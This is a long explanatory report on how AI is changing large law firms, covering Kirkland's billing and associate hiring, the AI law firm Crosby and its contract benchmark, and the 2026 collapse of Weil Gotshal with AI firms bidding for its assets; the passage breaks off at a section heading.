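Clients can also do the work in-house. Steven Croley, Ford's general counsel, said the carmaker was hiring more lawyers of its own and using outside firms less where AI makes it cheaper to do so. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports the same shift among British companies' legal teams. A firm loses the whole fee when a client takes work in-house, so it may do better to offer a discount.

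### What Kirkland has said about the billable hour

Ballis told the Financial Times that Kirkland already does "a number of matters" on value-based pricing, which ties the fee to the outcome of the work. He said the trend will accelerate and that the firm would "lean into it". He did not say in the interview that Kirkland would stop billing by the hour or that clients would pay less.

Andrew Kassof, a litigation partner on Kirkland's executive committee, said alternative fees brought in about 30% of the firm's litigation revenue in 2025, or more than $1 billion, up from a "modest" amount about five years earlier. He expects AI to suit such fees. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 16.4% average for large firms, which covers all their work. Kirkland's $1 billion is only about a tenth of its total revenue, so whether the firm is above average depends on its deal work, for which Kassof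 gave no figure.

By 2013, Kirkland had priced work this way for more than 20 years, according to its brochure *Partnering with Clients Through Legal Risk Sharing*. Several clients had held back 20% to 30% of the normal fee and paid a multiple of that amount if the case went well. For example, a client that held back $250,000 of a $1 million fee and agreed to pay double that amount for success would pay a total of $750,000 after a loss and $1.25 million after a win. Kirkland also used this structure for acquisitions, with success defined as completing the deal. AI makes these arrangements more attractive to the firm because it can now do the same work in fewer hours for the same fee.

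Some commentators have gone much further than Ballis. In *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Bet Isn't About Speed* (2026), LawFuel infers from Ballis's remarks that the billable hour is the platform's "real target". Enrique Colbert, general counsel of the retailer Wayfair, told Bloomberg Government that Kirkland's plan was "a few steps closer to killing the billable hour", which he would welcome as a client. But Casey Flaherty said in a Bloomberg Law article that the investment is unlikely to change Kirkland's business model fundamentally, according to olivianxai's *Would AI Give You a Discount?* (2026).

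Flaherty's view fits Kirkland's statements better so far. The firm could charge fixed fees for work where it can predict the hours and its platform saves many of them, and keep billing by the hour for work like a hostile takeover, which might last three weeks or a year.

### Associates' work and hours

AI is most useful for many of the tasks that large firms give junior associates, such as legal research, document review, assessing contracts and searching the documents that parties exchange in a lawsuit. Software such as ProVision now compiles side letter terms that a first-year associate might once have spent days copying, and the associate checks the result.

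Kirkland's platform draws heavily on people senior to that associate, including about 100 partners. The firm says it wants to make its leading partners' judgement available to every lawyer. Associates probably help train the system too. Kirkland says its fund formation tool improves whenever lawyers use it, and much of that use is probably associates correcting drafts. Equity partners who improve the system share any extra profit, while associates who do so are paid a salary and may be reducing the firm's future need for associates.

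Those associates already work long hours. In the 2025–26 survey reported in Legal Cheek's *How demanding is life at your dream firm?*, junior lawyers at Kirkland worked from 9:45am to 10:02pm on average, or 12 hours and 17 minutes a day. Legal Cheek is a British site, so this mostly describes London. In an apparently older round of the survey, covered in Managing IP's *Law firms must help juniors handle long hours*, Kirkland had the longest average day, at over twelve hours, and Latham was among the firms averaging over ten. Chambers' *Associate salary war is back on* reports shorter weeks for American associates, averaging 47 to 49 hours across 82 leading firms.

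AI won't necessarily shorten those days. An associate who has to bill 2,000 hours a year and usually spends 200 hours on each matter works on ten matters. If AI cuts the time per matter to 140 hours, she still has to bill 2,000, so she works on about 14. *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) cites a report from the legal software company Clio that AI is raising billable hours. Fixed fees would remove the reason to bill a set number of hours, but the firm would still profit from giving her more matters.

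### How juniors would learn

Routine work has always served two purposes, billing and training, as the law professor Nik Guggenberger told Axios (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026). An associate who reads 300 supply contracts before a merger learns what a normal termination clause looks like. Ten years later, as a partner, she notices at once when a clause is odd. If software screens the contracts and she reads only the five it flags as unusual, she may never learn to spot the ones it misses.

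Some of this worry is overstated. Junior lawyers learn much less from their 300th contract than from their 30th, and a system that records why partners made their choices could give first-years explanations that busy partners never had time for. In the recent trial, early use of AI did not reduce law students' later understanding. That is reassuring about the basics, but it can't show how five years of checking AI drafts affects a lawyer's judgement.

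Firms could also train associates on purpose. A partner could have a junior review a finished deal without AI, then compare her notes with what the firm's lawyers found at the time. This would probably teach more per hour than ordinary document review, but no client would pay for it. At the average associate rate of $798, 200 hours of such training a year would cost the firm up to about $160,000 in lost fees per associate. Under hourly billing, clients have been paying for much of associates' training, though invoices don't list it.

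A firm that doesn't train junior lawyers may eventually run short of knowledge to put into its AI system. Kirkland's platform draws on partners who learned by doing the work that AI is taking over. Deal terms and court decisions change, so in 2040 the firm will need experienced lawyers who can correct what its current partners put into the system.

### Hiring and class sizes

The largest American firms have started to hire fewer graduates. *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026), by NALP, an association of legal recruiters and careers staff, shows that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class of 2024. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that this was a 7.5% drop and the first since 2014. These firms accounted for more than half of the 940 jobs lost across private practice, although they provide only a third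 of law firm jobs for new graduates. The employment rate for all graduates was still 92.8%, the second highest on record, partly because the class was smaller.

AI probably explains little of this drop. Large firms hire many of their new associates from their summer associates, law students who work at the firm for a summer. The firms had already recruited fewer summer associates in 2023 and 2024, when AI could do much less legal work.

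More recent recruiting figures are mixed. NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026) reports that the average summer class for second-year law students fell from ten per office in 2023 to eight in 2025. The median office made only four offers for summer 2026, the fewest on record, but the total number of offers rose 0.4%. LSAC, which runs the American law school admission test, reports that summer classes at the largest firms were the smallest since 2012, and mentions economic uncertainty and AI as reasons for caution.

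Firms' hiring plans are stronger evidence of a change. A survey by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting found that 86% of large firms planned to have more associates by the end of 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes, according to Mealey's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says*. Citigroup and Hildebrandt think generative AI is the likely reason for the gap. According to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds*, Gretta Rusanow of Citigroup expects AI to remove potentially tens of thousands of hours of work from first- and second-year associates. If an associate works 2,000 hours a year, 20,000 hours is a year's work for ten associates.

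Most of the firms plan to favour experienced associates from other firms over new graduates. One firm can do this for years and let its competitors pay for the training. If they all do it, there will be fewer experienced associates to hire by the early 2030s, and their pay will rise.

### More legal work or fewer juniors

Some people expect cheaper legal work to create enough new demand to keep junior lawyers busy. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that AI may bring in business from people and companies whose legal needs now go unmet. Tiffany Tucker, a careers dean at the University of Houston Law Center, thinks AI may create new legal jobs, and already sees employers favouring students who can use it. But Engstrom also says firms rushing to put their lawyers' knowledge into AI could be preparing for a world that needs fewer lawyers.

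The optimists are right only if demand grows a lot. If AI cuts the hours spent on every matter by 30%, a firm needs 43% more matters to keep the same number of lawyers busy. So far AI hasn't reduced total hours. Billable hours at the average American firm rose 1.9% in 2025, but Thomson Reuters attributes much of that growth to tariffs and political upheaval, and hours at the hundred largest firms barely rose.

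Lower prices are unlikely to bring Kirkland 43% more mergers, since a company doesn't buy a competitor just because the legal work is cheaper. Demand is more likely to grow for work that clients currently skip. A company that signs 2,000 supplier contracts a year and has a lawyer read only the largest 100 might have all of them reviewed if the price fell far enough. But it could give that work to its own legal department or to an AI law firm such as Crosby, and neither would need a large firm's first-year associates.

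## Crosby, a law firm built around AI

Crosby reviews and negotiates everyday business contracts, mostly for start-ups trying to make sales. Ryan Daniels, a former associate at the law firm Cooley, and John Sarihan, a former engineering manager at the finance software company Ramp, founded the firm in New York in 2024. Its customers include Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and Clay, which makes software for sales teams. Some customers sign dozens of contracts a day, and a sale can stall for days while the contract waits for a lawyer.

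Most of the work involves three types of contract. In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), companies promise to keep each other's information secret. A master service agreement (MSA) sets the general terms on which one company supplies another, and a data processing agreement (DPA) says what the supplier may do with personal data. Crosby's home page, *The Agentic Law Firm Built for Execution*, also lists order forms, terms of service and pilot agreements.

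### One contract from start to finish

Suppose a start-up is selling scheduling software to a retail chain for $60,000 a year. The retailer's lawyers return the start-up's standard master services agreement (MSA) with 20 changes. They want 90 days to pay instead of 30, New York law instead of Delaware, and unlimited liability for data leaks instead of a cap of one year's fees. The contract is invented, but the steps follow accounts in Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster* and Lux Capital's *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billiable Hour for Laywers*.

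1. A salesperson at the start-up tags Crosby in Slack, the office messaging program, and attaches the contract. Crosby's intake software, Bailiff, identifies the type of contract, decides how urgent it is and assigns it to a lawyer.
2. AI agents compare each change with the start-up's playbook. It allows either state's law and up to 60 days to pay, so the agents accept New York and change 90 days to 60. The playbook doesn't cover unlimited liability, so they flag that for the lawyer.
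3. The lawyer checks the agents' edits and spends most of her time on liability. She offers a cap of two years' fees and gives up a smaller point in return.
4. Crosby sends back the marked-up contract, with comments that AI helped to write. The founders found that the other side accepts a change more readily if the comment explains it well.
5. The retailer's lawyers ask for three years' fees, and the contract returns to Crosby. This continues until both sides sign. Crosby keeps a record of what the start-up accepted, for use in the next negotiation.

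Crosby promises on its home page that lawyers review every contract. That may still be true of contracts, but in Artificial Lawyer's *The Crosby Story* (2026), an interview from June, Daniels said that agents were starting to do small jobs, such as updating a signature form, without a lawyer checking them.

### Speed and price

Crosby reported a median review time of 58 minutes in 2025 and guaranteed a reply within four hours on its home page. Daniels spoke of two, three or four hours in *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*, a 2026 Stanford Law School podcast. Crosby may have slowed down because it now handles longer contracts, or Daniels may have been giving a rough figure. These times are for one round of review, so the sale still takes weeks if the retailer's lawyers take a week over each reply.

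Crosby sets its price in advance. Daniels says it charges once per deal, however many rounds the deal takes, because a fee for each round would reward stubbornness. Sacra, a research company, estimates the typical fee at around $400 per contract review, which would buy half an hour of an associate's time at the largest American firms.

Crosby's profit on a $400 deal depends on the number of rounds. Upstarts Media reports that a lawyer often needs about 30 minutes for a review. If an hour of her time costs Crosby $150 (an invented figure), each round costs $75. Crosby has $250 left after two rounds and $25 after five, but loses $50 after six. Daniels says the firm often loses money on work it misprices, and that it would rather carry that risk than pass it on to clients.

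### Growth and the contract counts

Crosby has raised about $86 million in three rounds.

| Date | Raised | Led by | Scale at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $5.8 million | Sequoia Capital | Over 1,000 contracts reviewed since January |
| October 2025 | $20 million | Index Ventures and Bain Capital Ventures | 1,000 contracts every three weeks |
| March 2026 | $60 million | Lux Capital and Index Ventures | Over 100 customers |

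Crosby's last funding round valued the company at $400 million, including the new money, according to Preqin, a data provider. Crosby had 45 to 50 lawyers in June 2026 and more than 50 by late October.

Crosby's best-known figure, $1 billion, is the total value of the contracts it has negotiated, not its revenue, according to Global Legal Post's *Cooley-backed contract review start-up Crosby raises $60m in fresh funding*. The total was $30 million when the firm launched publicly in June 2025. In the invented example, the $60,000 the retailer pays each year would count towards the total, while Crosby would earn perhaps $400. Lux Capital refers to "billions" in transaction value, which is hard to reconcile with Crosby's own figure of just over $1 billion.

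The contracts are mostly small. They total $30 million across roughly 1,000 contracts, or about $30,000 each, though many NDAs have no price and lower the average.

Daniels told Stanford that Crosby had done almost 30,000 deals. This is plausible, since its pace in October 2025 would have produced about 17,000 contracts a year and the firm has grown since. But Crosby has sometimes counted contracts reviewed and sometimes deals done, and these may differ because one sale can include an NDA, an MSA and a DPA. If all 30,000 brought in $400 each, Crosby's revenue since it began would be about $12 million, or roughly what Weil earned every two days in 2025. Crosby's $400 million valuation therefore reflects what investors expect it to become.

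### Why Crosby is two companies

Those investors could not have bought shares in an ordinary American law firm. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers and from practising in a firm that a non-lawyer partly owns. It also bars lawyers from letting whoever pays for their work direct their professional judgement. The rule exists to protect clients. For example, an investor who owned half a law firm and needed cash might press its lawyers to settle a lawsuit early.

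Some places have looser rules. Arizona lets non-lawyers own law firms, and the legal AI company Eudia set one up there. In England, Garfield, an AI law firm that handles small claims, operates as a single regulated company.

Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Raises $5.8m Seed For ‘Hybrid AI Law Firm’* explains that Crosby is split into two companies. Crosby Legal PLLC is the law firm. It employs the lawyers and signs up the clients, and only lawyers can own it. Crosby Legal, Inc. is an ordinary corporation that builds the technology and can take money from venture capital funds. Under a service agreement, the corporation licenses its software to the law firm and can provide services such as sales, marketing and invoicing. It can also charge for work its AI does, if it is the sort of work a paralegal would do.

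These invented figures show how the money might move in a year. Clients pay the law firm $10 million. The firm spends $6 million on lawyers and insurance, pays the corporation $3.5 million for software and services, and has $500,000 left for its owners. The corporation spends $5 million on engineers and computing, so it loses $1.5 million, which the venture capital covers. If better AI later cuts the firm's spending on lawyers by $2 million, the firm can pay the corporation $2 million more, and the corporation makes a profit.

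The corporation can't collect whatever the law firm has left over, because that would look very much like sharing legal fees. Companies with this structure generally charge a fixed fee or their costs plus a margin, and must be able to defend the amount as a fair price for the services. Crosby hasn't disclosed its formula.

The structure also lets Crosby keep its profits, which Daniels says go back into research. The idea of pairing two companies came from Atrium, a start-up that tried the same arrangement from about 2018 and failed. Daniels tracked down its founders, and nearly all of them thought the idea was right but the AI wasn't ready.

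### Private equity and Wood Smith

Established law firms have begun using a similar split to bring in private equity. A firm moves its business side into a management services organisation (MSO), and investors buy a stake in it. Bloomberg Government's *Wake Up Call* describes the model as a way for investors to back a firm's brand and operations without owning its legal practice.

On 19 October 2026 Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a Los Angeles-area firm that mostly defends insurers and companies in court, announced that it had created an MSO so that the private equity firm Charlesbank Capital Partners could invest. The law firm has more than 550 lawyers in 43 offices, according to PE Hub's *Charlesbank backs law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman via new MSO* (2026). The deal is reportedly worth $700 million (Lewallen, 2026, *Kirkland and Weil advise as US insurance firm takes PE investment*).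 Kirkland and Weil advised on it. Nine days after the announcement, Weil's leaders recommended closing their firm.

Both structures keep investors out of the legal practice. Private equity funds are drawn to firms such as Wood Smith by their steady cash flow, and Charlesbank's money will pay for new markets, infrastructure, AI and data science. Crosby's backers are betting instead that software will take over most of the work. If the $700 million is the value of Wood Smith's whole management company, it comes to about $1.3 million per lawyer, compared with about $8 million for Crosby.

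These deals are becoming more common and are drawing regulators' attention. In June, Mergers & Acquisitions' *PE's Law Firm Roll-Up Strategy Faces New Guardrails, But Not Roadblocks* (2026) reported that Illinois was moving to tighten oversight of law firms' management companies, but that dealmakers expected well-designed deals to survive. Crosby practises from New York, so the Illinois plans may not affect it directly, but it would have a serious problem if New York decided that arrangements like this break Rule 5.4.

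### Who represents the client

When Crosby launched, Shruti Gurudanti of Rose Law Group asked whether the lawyer or the software company really represents the client. Her firm published the question with an extract from Bort's *With Crosby’s launch of a new kind of AI-powered law firm*. Formally, the lawyer does. Inhouse Counsel, another AI law firm, states in its engagement letter that the law firm and the technology company are separate and that using the software alone doesn't make anyone a client.

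In practice the law firm depends on the corporation for almost everything except lawyers, and the corporation's software shapes how those lawyers work. Daniels told Stanford that Crosby's lawyers had come to feel as if they worked for the AI system, which kept pushing them to go faster. Contracts arrived in a lawyer's queue unless she marked herself unavailable. Crosby changed this so that she asks for the next contract when she is ready. She can now also tell the agent that assigns work to send certain kinds of contracts to someone else.

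Those changes probably made the job more pleasant, but lawyers are still under pressure to work quickly. Every week, the whole staff looks at the average time lawyers spend per task, and a group of lawyers and engineers meets three times a week to discuss reviews that took more than about two hours. Ordinary law firms also put pressure on their lawyers, though usually to bill more hours. The pressure at Crosby can affect a lawyer's judgement even if nobody tells her what to advise. If she has 30 minutes for a contract, she may let a doubtful clause go.

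Crosby has a stronger answer on liability. In Sequoia Capital's interview with both founders, *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, Daniels said the firm has malpractice insurance and takes liability for all its work, and that it couldn't exist as a business otherwise. A start-up that asks a general model to review its contract doesn't get that commitment.

The promise is worth only what the firm and its insurer can pay. A tired lawyer at an ordinary firm might misread one client's liability clause, but if Crosby's agents misread a common clause the same way every time and the lawyers trust them, the mistake could reach hundreds of contracts before anyone notices.

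### Whether the work is good

Clients can easily see how fast Crosby is, but the quality of its work is much harder to judge. The start-up in the example will have its contract back by the afternoon. It may not find out whether the liability clause was any good until a data leak three years later. Daniels acknowledges this and says that even experts find the quality of legal work hard to verify, because senior lawyers disagree with one another more than junior ones do.

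Charging once per deal makes this worse, because the quickest way to finish a negotiation is to give in. Sonya Huang of Sequoia, one of Crosby's investors, raised the point in the interview. Sarihan replied that Crosby has lawyers and engineers who work only on quality, and that they measure whether the outcome suits the customer's interests and appetite for risk. This is a sensible precaution, but the measurements are not public.

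Crosby has published RedlineBench, a test showing that general models also give in too easily. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) covered the benchmark's release in June. Crosby and micro1, an AI training company, had lawyers act out three negotiations between a small software company and a large customer. At each turn, the lawyers listed what a good response had to do. The models received the same contracts and a playbook for their side.

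GPT-5.5 scored highest of the four models, at 50.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 lowest, at 44.4%. All four did worst on the opening move, scoring between 18% and 30%, even though this was where the lawyers agreed most about what mattered. The models passed 80% to 99% of the time when the right response was to accept the other side's change, but only 6% to 50% of the time when it was to push back.

The scores are a little hard to interpret, because Crosby and micro1 don't say how well a second lawyer would do against the first one's list. Newer models have also come out since. The models worked alone, so the scores don't measure Crosby's service, in which a lawyer can overrule them. But they do show how much Crosby needs that lawyer, since its pricing rewards quick concessions and the models tend to concede. The lawyer is the main safeguard, and the firm is trying to reduce the time lawyers spend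 on each contract.

Customers seem happy. Lux Capital says Crosby has processed over 2,000 contracts for Cursor, and Daniels says only one company has not continued after a trial. This is decent evidence that Crosby is fast and easy to use. A fairer test of quality would be for outside lawyers to compare its finished contracts with an ordinary firm's, without knowing which firm produced each.

### Why Crosby wants its own models

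According to TBPN Digest, Daniels said in March 2026 that Crosby would be moving from general models to its own fine-tuned ones within 18 months, or by about September 2027. Crosby had already experimented with fine-tuning in 2025 to write better comments.

Sarihan thinks general models reach about 90% accuracy with little effort, but that getting from there to 99% is very hard. One obstacle is that three or four responses to the same change in a negotiation can all be good, Daniels says, so they can't be graded the way code is, by whether the program runs. The founders' solution is to train on one person's choices at a time, because each lawyer is fairly consistent even though two lawyers may disagree about a clause. Daniels would eventually like every senior lawyer at Crosby to have agents that negotiate the way he or she does.

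Crosby also needs contracts to learn from. Its lawyers produce training data as they work, because each correction shows the system where it went wrong. Beyond that, the best public source is EDGAR, the database of companies' filings with the American securities regulator. Daniels says that AI developers have already used it heavily and that it doesn't suit smaller companies' contracts.

This helps to explain the bid for Weil's data. EDGAR has plenty of signed merger agreements but few of the drafts that led to them. Weil's drafts, which 董 lists among the data Crosby wants, would show the kind of back-and-forth that lawyers had to act out for RedlineBench. They would be less useful for Crosby's current work, since a fight over the price of a merger is a poor guide to what a retailer will accept in a software contract. The bid makes more sense if Crosby plans to take on bigger deals.

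The bid also fits what Daniels has said about buying law firms. Investors often ask why he doesn't buy one, and he replies that Crosby wants to screen every lawyer itself rather than take on 100 it doesn't know. Crosby is trying to recruit some of Weil's lawyers separately from its bid.

### How far it is to Weil's kind of work

An NDA runs to about two pages and an MSA to 15, but Daniels guesses that an MSA is 80 times as complex as an NDA, and a merger agreement probably 1,000 times. That would make a merger agreement about 12 times as complex as the MSAs Crosby already handles. The gap between Crosby's work and a whole merger is probably larger, because the agreement is only one part of the deal. Weil's lawyers also had to deal with tax, the buyer's loans, employees' contracts and competition authorities. When Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard, Weil defended the deal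 against an antitrust challenge.

Daniels was asked in June whether Crosby did mergers and said "not yet". Crosby sometimes helps with due diligence for a merger, because it already has the client's contracts and can pull out the relevant terms. Daniels has also thought about venture financings and fund formation. Those seem like reasonable next steps because the work is still based on contracts, and the founders' original idea was that payment terms in a two-page agreement look much like those in a 50-page one.

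But Crosby's method depends on repetition. It handles thousands of similar contracts a year, so it can learn from its mistakes quickly and afford to lose money on some of them. Even a very busy merger practice handles far fewer deals, and they vary more. A single bad clause in one can cost a client more than all of Crosby's fees to date. Atrium had trouble even with much smaller deals. It started with cheap legal work for start-ups' early funding rounds, but according to TBPN Digest's *Crosby co-founder Ryan Daniels on building an AI-powered law firm* (2025), those clients moved to large law firms when they raised more.

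Large bankruptcies are even further from Crosby's current work. Weil handled the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, in which thousands of creditors competed for what was left and a judge had to approve the important steps. Bain Capital Ventures' *Crosby Is Building the Agentic Law Firm of the Future* lists litigation among the fields Daniels hopes to enter eventually, but a record of 30,000 software deals would help little in a courtroom.

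## Weil Gotshal's collapse and the bids for what remained

Weil had revenue of $2.078 billion in 2025 and was still profitable when its partners voted to close it. The firm fell apart because too many partners left within a couple of months in the autumn of 2026. Crosby, a law firm built around AI, and two other AI law firms then bid for some of what remained.

### Slow growth and a change of leaders

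Weil's revenue grew by less than 3% in 2025, while the 50 largest firms averaged just over 13%, according to Fortune figures cited in *AI-byråerna slåss om Weils kvarlevor* (Colliander, 2026), an article on a Swedish business site. Lat also blames the collapse on Weil's profitability growing more slowly than its peers'.

If two firms start with the same profit per partner, and it grows by 3% a year at one and 13% at the other, partners at the faster-growing firm earn about a third more after three years. A partner with loyal clients can move rather than wait for her own firm to catch up. The average equity partner at Kirkland already earned about twice as much as one at Weil.

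Weil was also changing its leaders. Barry Wolf had run the firm as executive partner for 16 years and planned to retire at the end of 2027. In February 2025, the firm set up a committee to direct its strategy, chaired by Michael Aiello, the head of its corporate practice (Weil, 2025). On 17 March 2026, it named Ramona Nee, who co-led its American private equity practice, as Wolf's successor (Weil, 2026). Jonathon Soler was to become sole managing partner. By mid-November, Aiello had left, and Nee and Soler were on their way to other firms.

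### From Aiello's move to the wind-down

Aiello moved to Cravath in September with five other deal partners. The damage went beyond the loss of six people because he was the firm's highest-paid partner and was supposed to be planning its future, so his colleagues could reasonably take his departure as a bad sign. *Nu cirkulerar AI-byråerna över Weils kvarlevor* (Johansson, 2026) reports that Simpson Thacher and Sullivan & Cromwell also recruited senior Weil partners and teams.

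Nearly 50 partners left Weil in 2026, and the firm lost at least $500 million of business, according to Law.com's sources, cited in *Weil Gotshal partners vote to dissolve firm* (Li, 2026). That is about 24% of Weil's 2025 revenue, or at least $10 million per departing partner.

A firm that loses a quarter of its revenue usually loses much more than a quarter of its profit. In an invented example, a firm has 100 equity partners, revenue of $1 billion and costs of $500 million, so each partner makes $5 million. Ten partners leave and take $240 million of business with them. Some associates go too, but the firm still has its leases and most of its staff, so its costs fall by only $60 million. The other 90 partners now share $320 million, or about $3.6 million each. A partner who turned down a $4.5 million offer from another firm before the departures would probably accept it afterward.

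On 20 October, LawFuel's *Weil Gotshal Negotiating Merger Deal, Partners Told* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Law report that Weil was negotiating a merger with an unnamed firm. The other firm was probably Willkie Farr & Gallagher, since Colliander reports that Weil's merger talks with Willkie broke down. Nee then declined to take over as leader.

It isn't clear why the talks failed, but by then a merger would have been a poor deal for most rivals. They might have taken on Weil's leases and other debts along with its lawyers, when they could wait and hire the teams they wanted without the debts. LawFuel's *Weil’s Former Partners Hire Counsel* (2026) points out this weakness of partnerships.

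On 28 October Weil's management committee recommended "an orderly wind-down", and partners were due to vote within days, according to Peacock (2026) in *Weil management recommends ‘orderly wind-down’*. Weil, which had handled the bankruptcies of Enron and Lehman Brothers, hired the consultancy AlixPartners and the law firm Davis Polk as its restructuring advisers.

### The vote and the plan of liquidation

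Weil's partners voted to dissolve the firm on Tuesday 10 November, according to Law360's *Weil Partners Vote To Dissolve Firm*, and Li reports that 97% were in favour. But LawFuel dates the Plan of Liquidation, under which the firm pays its debts and sells what it owns, to Friday 13 November. The partners may have approved the plan in Tuesday's vote, and the firm may have announced it on Friday.

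A three-member committee runs the wind-down. Wolf will stay on as a special consultant until the end of the year, or longer if the work continues into 2027, as it almost certainly will. The New York firm Stroock & Stroock & Lavan also wound down out of court under a three-member committee. It adopted its plan on 17 November 2023 and finished on 31 December 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Former Law Firm Stroock & Stroock & Lavan LLP Completes Dissolution* (2026). At the same pace, Weil would finish around the end of 2028.

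The committee's main tasks are to collect what clients owe and to pay creditors, chiefly landlords. Three months of unpaid fees, for example, would come to about $500 million. The committee has to collect that money after most of the lawyers who did the work have left, and clients have less reason to pay promptly once they no longer need the firm.

Partners get paid only after the creditors. About ten former partners, who left within the past five years but before the recent rush of departures, have hired a lawyer, Peter Wang of Foley & Lardner. The group is looking into whether Wolf and the rest of management breached their duties to the partners, though nobody has established any wrongdoing. Weil reportedly believes it can pay all its debts. If it can't, the case could end up in bankruptcy court, and creditors might try to recover money the firm already paid to former partners.

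### Where the lawyers went

Soler is taking the largest group, 120 lawyers from Weil's private funds practice, to Gibson Dunn. That is three times the number in early reports. Nee is joining Kirkland with 40 lawyers. Together, the two groups are about 13% of Weil's roughly 1,200 lawyers. LawFuel's *Skadden Joined by ‘Celebrated’ IP Trial Law Team From Weil* (2026) reported on 19 November that Skadden had hired Weil's intellectual property trial team. Weil's restructuring chair, Matt Barr, and several bankruptcy lawyers were also in advanced talks with Skadden at the time of the vote.

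Whoever buys Weil's model fund documents will compete with the 120 people in Soler's group, who know how to use them. The group's lawyers do the kind of work that Kirkland chose for its first AI tool. Because they are moving together, they can still tell one another, for example, why Weil refused a certain investor's request in 2024, even if nobody wrote the reason down.

### What Weil had built

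Weil had more AI tools of its own than many large firms. The one with the clearest value to a buyer is DealVision360, a database of terms from private transactions the firm advised on. Weil (2026) called it the industry's most extensive database of its kind when it won a legal technology award in March.

Suppose a private equity firm is buying a company for $1 billion and has to agree on the fee it will owe if its financing falls through. The seller wants 7% of the price. If the database shows 40 similar deals with a typical fee of 5%, the buyer's lawyer can argue for that, which would lower the possible fee by $20 million. (The deal and its numbers are invented.)

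Weil also had a group called LASER ("Lawyer-Augmented Solutions Engineering and Research") that developed AI tools. LASER and the firm's litigators built BenchMark, which Weil announced on 25 August in the same release as its agreement with Google Cloud. BenchMark searches a judge's public record, including opinions, hearing transcripts and rulings from the bench, for patterns. A lawyer who wants a judge to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit could use it to find out which arguments have persuaded that judge before and what the judge tends to ask about at hearings. Caroline Zalka, Weil's head of securities litigation, said litigators were using it in cases throughout the firm.

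Weil had already helped develop some of the applications in Gemini Enterprise for Legal, the Google product covered by the agreement, according to the firm's summary of the press coverage. Andrew Simon, the firm's chief AI and innovation officer, said, "We learn from their engineers and they learn from ours" (quoted by Weil from The American Lawyer). Weil's committee can't sell Gemini because it is still Google's product, and Google keeps whatever its engineers learned.

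### Whether AI played any part

AI probably had very little to do with the collapse. Weil had already fallen behind its rivals in 2025, and Lat and others attribute the collapse mainly to problems with growth, pay and the departure of senior partners. LawFuel, which has covered Weil's AI tools in some detail, also rejects the idea that AI caused it. Even Nic Vetta, whose AI law firm wants some of Weil's assets, says that Weil wasn't doing badly financially and broke up because leading partners left.

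AI spending could in theory have driven partners away by reducing their profits. Weil hasn't published its AI budget, but if it had spent about 1% of its revenue, as Kirkland plans to, it would have spent about $21 million a year. The partners who left took with them business worth at least 24 times that amount.

It is more plausible that some partners wanted to join a firm that could afford a better AI system, and Nee is going to Kirkland. But Kirkland also pays its equity partners about twice as much on average, and that alone would be reason enough to move.

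Vetta thinks more top partners will ask whether they need a large firm at all. AI could make this more likely, because a partner who needs fewer associates can more easily set up on her own. But Vetta is trying to recruit such partners, and the main moves from Weil don't support the theory. Those partners went to Cravath, Simpson Thacher, Gibson Dunn, Kirkland and Skadden, which are all large, established firms, so they seem to have wanted a stronger big firm.

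### Why the tools didn't keep partners

Nee and Soler both promoted Weil's technology in the August release. Nee spoke of combining the best technologies with the best legal judgment, and Soler said that developing AI with clients made Weil's lawyers "better partners". Less than three months later, both were leaving. BenchMark was new and probably few partners had come to rely on it, so their departures are weak evidence about whether technology can keep people at a firm. But there are good reasons to think better tools wouldn't have changed much.

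A tool gives a partner a reason to stay only if she would miss it at her next firm. She wouldn't miss Gemini, because any firm can buy it. BenchMark uses public records, so a rival with competent engineers could build something similar. DealVision360 is harder to copy, and it was probably Weil's best chance of keeping deal lawyers. But a private equity partner who moves from Weil to Kirkland gives up DealVision360 and gets CTRAN, Kirkland's database of past deals.

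The gain from a shared tool is also spread across the whole partnership, while a rival's offer goes to one person. Say a partner earns $6 million and a rival offers her $9 million. An AI system that saves her team $1 million a year on fixed-fee work wouldn't close the gap even if she kept all the savings. It might persuade her to stay if the rival offered $6.2 million.

Kirkland's platform could give clients more reason to stay when a partner leaves than Weil's tools did. If it eventually cuts the cost of legal work on a fund or a merger so much that clients get used to a lower fixed fee, a departing partner may be unable to match that fee at another firm. Weil's tools were not close to cutting costs that much, and Kirkland hasn't shown that its platform is either.

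### A bid and two expressions of interest

The press has called all three AI law firms bidders for Weil's assets, but they have gone to different lengths.

| | Crosby | Scissero | Vetta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of approach | Letter of intent, reported as a bid | Formal expression of interest | Reported interest |
| What it wants | Trademark, brand and some internal data | Technology, intellectual property and data, especially DealVision360 | Precedents, playbooks and the systems that organise them |
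| Weil's lawyers | Trying to hire some | In talks with several | Also wants to hire some |

Crosby bid first, submitting a letter of intent on 29 October, 12 days before the partners voted. The Information learned of the bid from a person familiar with it, and TechCrunch confirmed it the next day, according to LawFuel. A letter of intent usually sets out what a buyer wants and the rough terms, but leaves both sides free to withdraw from the main deal. Crosby's financial terms are undisclosed.

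Scissero, an AI law firm with offices in London and New York, told Artificial Lawyer that it had formally expressed interest. Johansson's article, which follows a report in the legal publication Non-Billable, calls this a bid and dates it to Sunday 1 November. Scissero's description is probably right, because it comes from an interview with the firm's founder, Mathias Strasser. A company that expresses interest asks to be included in a sale but need not name a price.

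The evidence for Vetta's approach is weaker. Artificial Lawyer's headline called it a bid, but the claim that Vetta was interested in Weil's documents is based on what the publication "understands", in LawFuel's words. Vetta had launched in London only in September.

### What each firm might do with the assets

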